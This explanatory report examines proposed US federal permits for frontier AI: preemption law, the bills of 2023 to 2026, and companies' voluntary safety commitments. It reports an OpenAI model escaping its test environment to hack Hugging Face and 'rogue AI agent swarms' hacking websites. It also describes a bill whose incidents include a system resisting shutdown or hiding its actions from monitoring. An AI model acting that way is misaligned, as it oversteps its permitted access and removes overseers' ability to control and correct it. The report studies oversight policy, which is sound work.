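# Federal permits for AI in the United States: objections from intrusion and federalism, and the system of lawsuits, state laws and voluntary commitments they would replace

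## What is a federal permit, and who in the American system may require one?

A federal permit requirement for AI would bar companies from releasing a powerful AI model until a federal body had allowed it. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced in existence. Congress has never enacted such a requirement. Instead, the United States relies on voluntary commitments by AI companies, federal testing that is nominally voluntary, state laws, and lawsuits after someone has been harmed.

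Many opponents object that a permit would give Washington too much control over speech and industry. Some, including some of the same people, object that it would take power from the states. The strength of each objection depends on what a permit does that milder rules do not, and on how the Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states.

A permit, also called a licence or pre-approval, lifts a general prohibition for one applicant. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point about the word "authorize" in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting. No one would say that a state "authorizes" its residents to brush their teeth, the Court observed, because the word only makes sense where the activity would otherwise face some restriction. An agency that examines every new model but cannot keep any of them off the market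 is therefore not issuing permits.

### Five tools, from light to heavy

Suppose a company in Oregon has just finished training a frontier model called Heron and wants to sell access to it across the country next month. The company's own tests suggest that Heron writes excellent software and that, with some coaxing, it gives real help to someone trying to break into a hospital's computers.

The lightest tool is disclosure, which requires the company to publish certain facts, such as what it tested Heron for and what it found. The company can still release the model on the planned day without fixing the hospital problem, provided the published account is true and complete. Any pressure to fix the problem has to come from customers, journalists, insurers or courts.

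Under a notification rule, the company must also tell a particular agency, say thirty days ahead, that Heron will be released and what the tests showed. This gives officials time to warn hospitals or to ask the company to wait, though the company may decline.

A required safety plan governs more of the company's own work. Before releasing a model, the company must write down which dangers it will test for, what result would count as too dangerous and what it will do in that case, and then follow the plan. If the plan allows a model with Heron's hacking skill to be released only with certain safeguards, releasing it without them breaks the law. The company writes the plan, however, so it can limit its own duties by writing a lax one. A legislature can address this by setting minimum contents or letting an agency reject the plan. If the agency can also hold up the release until it is satisfied,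 it has something close to a permit power. California's frontier-model statute, SB 53, is a mild example of a safety-plan requirement. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes it as a light-touch law requiring safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes.

Under a power to stop a product already on sale, the company chooses the release date and the government acts afterwards. For example, Heron goes on the market, criminals use it against a hospital, and the agency orders the company to withdraw it. The government normally has to find the problem and justify the order while people keep using the product. With AI, the order may also fail to remove the product from use. The company can switch Heron off in an afternoon if it runs only on the company's servers, but if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers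 that make up the trained system), thousands of people may have copies that no order to the company can recall.

Under a permit requirement, by contrast, the company cannot release Heron until it persuades the agency to approve the release. If the agency is short of staff or cannot decide, the company waits, unless the statute makes approval automatic after a set time. A permit requirement tends to keep some harmless models off the market, whereas a stop-sale power tends to leave some harmful ones on it for too long.

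This ordering is rough. A safety-plan law with heavy fines may burden a company more than a permit that an agency grants within a week, and legislatures often combine several tools in one statute. But a permit is the only tool that requires the company to get somebody else's consent before it can release Heron, and the objection about government intrusion is mostly to that requirement.

### Who holds the power

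Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The important one for AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Selling a model over the internet to customers in all fifty states is clearly interstate commerce, so Congress could readily base a permit statute on that power. Other parts of the Constitution, especially its protection of speech, might still limit what the permit could cover.

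The states need no such list, because they hold what lawyers call the police power. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes this as the general power of governing, which includes regulation for public health, safety and welfare. States use it to license doctors, drivers and barbers. A state could in principle use it to require a permit for Heron, at least for sale or use within its borders.

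The president has much less power to require a permit. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it generally cannot displace a state law by itself, as Bullock explains of the order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. An agency can write binding rules that can displace state law, but only within the authority Congress has given it. A federal permit in the strict sense therefore needs an act of Congress.

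When federal and state laws conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The clause gives Congress no new power to legislate, so a federal statute that displaces state law must still rest on a power granted elsewhere in the Constitution, such as the power over commerce.

### How federal law displaces state law

Lawyers call this displacement preemption, and it comes in three kinds.

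Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states from making laws about what airlines charge, where they fly or what services they offer. When state officials tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares, the Supreme Court held that the Act blocked them.

Field preemption does not require such a clause. It applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that judges infer that Congress left the states no room to legislate. It invalidates even state laws that agree with federal law. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to violate the federal requirement that certain foreign nationals carry a registration document. Nuclear safety is another preempted field. Judges are reluctant to find field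 preemption, though. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has rejected the argument that a detailed federal scheme alone proves that Congress meant to exclude the states.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law when no one can obey both. The Court's example is a federal rule against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state rule against selling avocados with less than 8%. The doctrine also overrides state laws that a company could obey along with federal law but that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. This "obstacle" version is more disputed, since judges must decide what Congress's purpose was. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon it, but as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

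Suppose Congress required a permit for Heron and wrote nothing about the states, and California required an additional safety test. The company could obey both governments by running the test. The dispute would be over whether Congress meant the federal permit to rule out further state requirements. The Court has sometimes started such cases from a presumption against preemption, under which federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress's contrary purpose was "clear and manifest". But it has applied that presumption inconsistently, so a company planning a release could not predict the outcome.

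### Floors and ceilings

Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating whether its rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal hazardous-waste law is a floor because the statute preserves states' right to impose more stringent requirements.

The best-known example of a federal ceiling involves airbags. Federal regulators once let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags gradually. A later lawsuit under state law accused Honda of negligence for building a car without a driver's airbag. In 2000 the Court blocked the suit because a duty to install airbags would have defeated the federal aim of a "variety and mix" of devices. But in 2011 it let a similar suit against Mazda go ahead. The federal rule in that case let carmakers choose between two types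 of rear seatbelt, but the justices concluded that preserving the choice had not been a significant federal objective. Whether a federal standard is a ceiling can therefore depend on the agency's reasons for writing it as well as on its text.

Congress has also divided authority between the federal government and the states. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of federal decisions about new technologies and finds that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area, and that when it displaces state law it typically puts a federal rule in its place. In 1967, for example, Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but let California, which had regulated first, apply for a waiver. With nutrition labels, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them.

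If the permit is a ceiling, Heron needs only federal consent, but if it is a floor, Heron must also satisfy whatever Oregon, Texas or New York requires. The federalism objection therefore applies mostly to a permit that is also a ceiling, because one that is only a floor adds a federal decision and leaves the states nearly all the power they had.

### What neither side may do

In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to legislate or to refrain from legislating. A 1992 federal law had made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" or "license" sports gambling, without making sports gambling itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its own ban, and the sports leagues sued. The Court ruled for New Jersey and dismissed the distinction between commanding a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one as "empty". It reasoned, among other things,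 that voters should be able to tell which government to blame for a rule, and that Congress weighs a programme more carefully when it has to pay for it.

This limit, known as the anti-commandeering doctrine, still allows Congress to regulate people and companies directly, and those regulations override conflicting state laws. Although the airline statute is worded as a command that no state shall enact certain laws, the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints, and therefore considered it valid. Congress may also let a state choose between running a federal programme itself and leaving it to federal officials, or allow states to regulate an activity only if they meet federal standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

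A permit passes this test easily because its prohibition applies to the developer. But Congress could not require California's officials to process the applications. A ban on state AI laws without a federal rule for companies is more open to legal challenge. Hung (2026) examines how the doctrine applies to the ten-year ban that the Senate struck from a bill in July 2025.

States may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. Judges infer this rule from the Commerce Clause even where Congress has passed no law, which is why lawyers call it the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The leading modern case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around freely, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls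 on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass laws whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected any rule that would almost automatically strike down such laws, since virtually every state law has effects outside the state.

The producers also relied on an older test, under which a law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on that too, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Sotomayor and Kagan thought judges could weigh these, but that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Barrett thought they had alleged one. The test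 survives, with a warning that judges should use it with "extreme caution".

So if Oregon required permits of Californian developers and exempted its own, courts would very probably strike down the law; Bullock gives almost this example. If Oregon required permits of all developers, a challenger would have only the weaker claim of undue burden. Congress could override Oregon's permit by statute.

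### Where private lawsuits come in

State law also includes most tort law, which judges largely developed case by case. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or the sale of a defective product, for which the injured person can sue for money. If criminals used Heron to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for releasing the model without reasonable safeguards. A verdict against the developer would work rather like a regulation, because other companies would add the missing safeguards to avoid paying damages too. This is why the airbag suit could conflict with a federal rule even though no state had passed an airbag law.

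A federal permit can therefore affect private lawsuits as well as state statutes, depending on small differences in how Congress words the law. The Supreme Court generally reads a federal law that displaces state "requirements" as also displacing duties under tort law. But it read a boat safety law that displaced "a law or regulation" as covering only the enactments of legislatures and agencies, so injured people could still sue.

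Congress can also add a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain state laws or lawsuits. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that one recent draft AI bill would preserve state laws "of general applicability". Savings clauses do not always protect a lawsuit. The car-safety statute had one that preserved liability under common law, the judge-made law that includes torts, but the Court still blocked the airbag suit.

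Even if a lawsuit goes ahead, a permit may help the defendant. In many states a company can offer its compliance with government regulations as evidence that its product was not defective, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have treated that compliance as conclusive.

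## Which federal permits for AI have been proposed?

The proposals that most clearly amount to a federal permit for AI date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the bills members of Congress introduced or negotiated in 2025 and 2026 would require less. Some would give federal testers access to a model before its release, and others would let officials block a particular model or shut one down after an incident. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

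### Licensing plans of 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out reasoning that recurs in most of the later proposals. The group included academics as well as staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that frontier models pose three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, beyond the reach of their developers' safeguards.

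The group concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. To enforce safety standards, it suggested either an authority that finds and punishes violations or a licence for deploying a frontier model, and potentially for developing one. It did not choose between them, and it warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. It also conceded that its definition of a frontier model, which depends on what a model *could* do, was too imprecise for a regulation. Most later proposals solved that problem by measuring the computing used in training or by describing the feared capabilities.

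In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed licensing AI companies as part of a framework for legislation, which Blumenthal's office published. Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might share enforcement. The framework also called for export controls on advanced models and bans on some harms, such as explicit deepfakes of real people. It was an outline and included no deadlines or appeal procedure.

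In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower plan. According to MeriTalk, the federal government would oversee the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, but only to guard against four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Licences would come in tiers, so a developer might be allowed to publish a low-risk model freely but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

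The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into a model bill the same month. The bill sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised and would have created a federal agency with emergency powers to run the scheme. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed a permit, while developers of plainly harmless ones could have applied for a quick exemption. Congress did not take up the bill.

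Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a two-stage permit for only the largest AI projects. A company would need the regulator's approval before starting a large training run and again before deploying the finished model, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador bases the permit on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, both of which require the firm to show by experiment that its product is safe. Salvador also acknowledges several obstacles. The regulator would have to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, find experiments reliable enough to establish it, let harmless models through without much delay, and deal with companies that deploy without permission.

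### Mandatory testing without a power to refuse

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which drops the licence they had proposed earlier. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different threshold, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

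Developers of covered systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over whatever it requests, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Deploying means making the system available outside the developer's custody, so publishing the weights counts, but using the model inside the company does not.

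Under the bill, no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a ban on deployment with an exception for those who comply resembles a permit. Suppose the department tests Heron and finds that it helps people break into hospital computers. The department sends the company a formal report on the risks and may recommend ways to contain them. The company can release Heron the next morning without changing anything. It breaks the law only if it stayed out of the programme or withheld material. The bill has no appeal clause, which is unsurprising because it does not provide for refusals on safety grounds. It also does not mention state law.

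The bill does give officials some informal leverage, because it sets no deadline for the department's requests and no procedure for contesting them. A company that thought a demand for its weights unnecessary would have to comply, delay the release or risk the daily fine. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a regulatory blog, calls this "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. There is some support for that prediction in the bill, which requires the Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme must also develop options, including "potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seems likely. Congress would still have to pass another statute to adopt any of this, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

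The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegisLetter showed no further action by June 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

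### The proposals of 2026

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could with modification perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It sets no computing threshold (U.S. Congress, 2026). It could therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little computing, but a company would find it harder to tell in advance whether the law applied.

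Warner's bill requires the provider to register the model and give the National Security Agency its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the fine is at least $100,000 for each day a non-compliant model remains available. Executive Order 14409 had already invited companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that Warner's bill makes access for testing compulsory but doesn't require the government's approval or oblige the company to fix anything.

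Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies must keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days.

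The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to use those controls, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include a system that resists a lawful shutdown or hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day. The only state laws the bill displaces are open-records laws, which might otherwise expose what companies submit.

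Congressman Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to two recent events. An OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Commerce Department had used export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The bill does not clearly cover either event. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that breaks out of a test is still being tested. A worrying capability does not count as an incident, so the Secretary could not use the emergency power on another model with the same hacking abilities if nothing had yet gone wrong.

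The proposal closest to a permit came from talks among John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported the main terms for Reuters on 11 September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing Senate aides and a lobbyist. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models. A second Reuters report, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

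*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft bill covered only the most advanced models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The strength of the blocking power and the choice of who would run the safety tests were still under discussion. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

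The draft would also have overridden state AI laws in exchange for federal rules, as would two House proposals, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act. This put the negotiators at odds with some of the strongest supporters of federal rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Common Cause, Consumer Reports and others asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

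On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks were at a standstill, according to Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

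On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and secure access to a model 45 days before its release, about twice the notice in Warner's July bill. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

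There is also an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. All the bills of 2025 and 2026 lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The table compares the three designs that differ most in what they would let the government do.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) |
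|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The most advanced capabilities | More than $100 million of computing, and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who decides | No one rules on safety; the Energy Department runs the tests | The federal government | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Stage | Before release | Before release | After a serious incident |
| Effect of a refusal or order | No refusal on safety grounds; fines for not taking part | The company may not release the model | The company must restrict or shut down the system |
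| Appeal | No clause | Federal court | The Secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington |
| State law | Not mentioned | Overrides state AI laws | Displaces only open-records laws |
| Last known step | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 | Talks stalled in September 2026; no published text | In a House committee |

### Permits, blocks and stop orders

A permit keeps a model off the market until an agency approves it. Under the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, a company could release a model unless officials acted to block it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model already in use stays in use until the Secretary issues an order.

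The risk that a slow or understaffed agency could hold up a whole industry is therefore a good objection to the licences proposed in 2023 and 2024. It is a much weaker objection to the Senate draft and has almost no force against the Kill Switch Act, under which delay favours the company. The concern that an administration would punish a company it dislikes applies to blocking powers and shutdown orders as well as licences, because officials could use either one against a single company.

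A blocking power can work like a permit in practice. If blocks are common or hard to predict, a company may not want to announce a release date until officials have privately assured it that they won't block the release. How far this happens depends on details the Senate negotiators had not settled, such as how long officials have to decide and whether the company must sue to lift a block or the government must sue to impose one. If the government had to sue, it would need to persuade a judge before it could block a release, so companies would have less reason to wait for private assurances.

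### The case for prior approval

The main argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms cannot be undone. A lawsuit can compensate a hospital for a week of lost business, but it can do little for the victims of an epidemic that began with a model's advice on engineering a virus. The developer also might not have enough money to pay them. A shutdown order comes too late for people already harmed, and it cannot recall model weights that have already been published.

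This argument is strongest when a company plans to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can shut it down, but even a short period of access could be enough for a user to get dangerous instructions or for an automated attack to spread.

Supporters also argue that companies should not judge the safety of their own products. ARI and its co-signatories wrote that AI firms had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." This is a good argument for compulsory testing by outsiders, but supporters of permits must also show that companies would release a model after an outside test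 had found it dangerous. Publishing the result and the threat of lawsuits might deter most companies, but supporters of permits think the exceptions could be catastrophic.

Companies in other dangerous industries already need federal approval to sell a new drug, build a new type of airliner for sale or operate a nuclear reactor in the United States, and few people regard these requirements as tyrannical. These precedents counter the claim that prior approval is foreign to American law, but they are less helpful for judging whether approval would work for AI. A drug does not change after approval, and its makers test it for a defined use, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, and users may connect it to new tools or retrain it in ways that give it abilities it lacked when the regulator examined it.

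The first difficulty that Anderljung and colleagues identified is that dangerous capabilities are hard to detect. If so, there is reason to look for them before release, but also reason to doubt that a regulator would find them. The group recommends repeating the assessment when important new information emerges after deployment. A permit built on that advice would be provisional, and the agency would also need a power to suspend it, something like the Kill Switch Act's shutdown order.

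Supporters of that Act make a different, commercial argument. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and argues that customers will trust a system its developer can stop. This is a better argument for a shutdown capability than for a permit, which can delay the release of a model even if its shutdown controls work.

The incidents of summer 2026 support regulation more clearly than they support a release permit. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only when a company offers a model to outsiders would not have covered the break-in. The ARI letter proposes examining models before they are deployed "both internally and externally", which would include a company's own use of them. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval before training begins. Earlier approval would catch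 dangers that a release permit misses, but regulators would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model.

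## What have AI companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept their promises?

Opponents of permits point out that the leading developers already test their models and have promised to continue. Since 2023 the companies have made such promises to two presidents, at an international summit and in policies they wrote themselves. From what is publicly visible, they have kept about half of their 2023 promises. Many of the later promises are too vague to break, and the companies can rewrite the more specific ones.

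### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They promised to guard unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could do, and support research on social risks and on problems such as climate change.

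The companies meant to follow these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any already released. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody created a way to monitor compliance, and that a company faced no penalty for breaking a commitment.

Sixteen companies, including Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, again with no penalties for breaking them. The promise with the most lasting effect was to publish a safety framework, a voluntary safety plan that covers decisions about training and releasing a model. Twelve companies have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six others that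 promised one but did not publish it, including Mistral and Zhipu.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let government staff examine the models directly but gave them no power to block a release. The broader federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also formally voluntary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order.

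On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate, Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

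Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out that it is not legally enforceable, though according to the accord's text it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps". The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether the signatories have complied.

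### How well they have complied

More evidence exists about the 2023 promises. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and settled the rest with the whole team.

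The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, the average if Palantir gets full marks instead of none.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated media, but the 92% average overstates their performance, because half the companies made no audio or image models and most of that half passed by default.

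A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing any. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish an impressive account of a security programme it barely staffs.

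Public documents also cannot show whether a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The study does show that, more than a year after nearly all the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on reputation, because customers and journalists cannot punish a company for a breach they don't know about.

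Safety frameworks could make compliance easier to check, but the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined were mostly vague. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third.

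The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so it is not surprising that a young industry falls short. It is fairer to compare each company with what the companies have already adopted among them. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve on each point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

These scores measure what companies have promised, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. But vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has complied. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable in terms an outsider could verify. In one of the clearer failures, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

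The September accord addresses some gaps in the frameworks. None of its six signatories had scored above 25% on internal audit, and only OpenAI had a well-defined board committee for safety. How much the accord helps will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. None of the twelve frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic's called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve a process that produced bad decisions.

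Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. But the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Flexibility and competitive pressure

Voluntary measures have the advantage of speed. The six companies signed the accord while Senate talks on a binding law were stalled, and if they meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and they can replace a useless test in a week, while an agency might need months to amend a rule. For example, companies worked out their own danger thresholds and tests in their frameworks, and the European Union and California later wrote rules that rely on them.

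Companies sometimes act on safety concerns to their own disadvantage. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of such concerns, although no federal permit law required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". This is evidence for the voluntary approach, but OpenAI made the decision a few months after its model had broken into Hugging Face, while Congress and the White House were watching closely. Outsiders also rarely learn when a company has similar doubts and releases a model anyway.

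The usual objection to voluntary commitments is that a company can relax them when competition tightens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, which puts pressure on it to weaken its commitments. Some frameworks explicitly allow this. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether the extra risk from its own is acceptable.

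In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors carried on. It published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues compare favourably with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that weakened commitments without clear justification. Even so, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise about what it would do in a dangerous situation before anyone could rely on it.

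*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how common such weakening is by comparing successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. The companies also added 173 commitments, and if those count as changes, the share falls to just under half. In its most recent revision, though, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

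When companies published accounts of changes to their commitments, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes and did not even hint at 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a danger threshold partly by whether AI could double the pace of AI research. It later removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and no second person coded the documents independently. Zhu also cautions that an omission does not prove that a company intended to hide anything.

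A company can have a good reason to weaken a promise that its rivals have not made. If the most careful developer stops alone, its customers can move to a less careful one, and the public may be no safer. But this is also a good reason to want a rule that binds all developers, which no single company can provide. It supports common minimum safeguards more directly than it supports permits. For instance, a law requiring every developer to protect its model weights would remove much of the disadvantage of doing so, without anyone having to approve each release.

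### When a promise becomes enforceable

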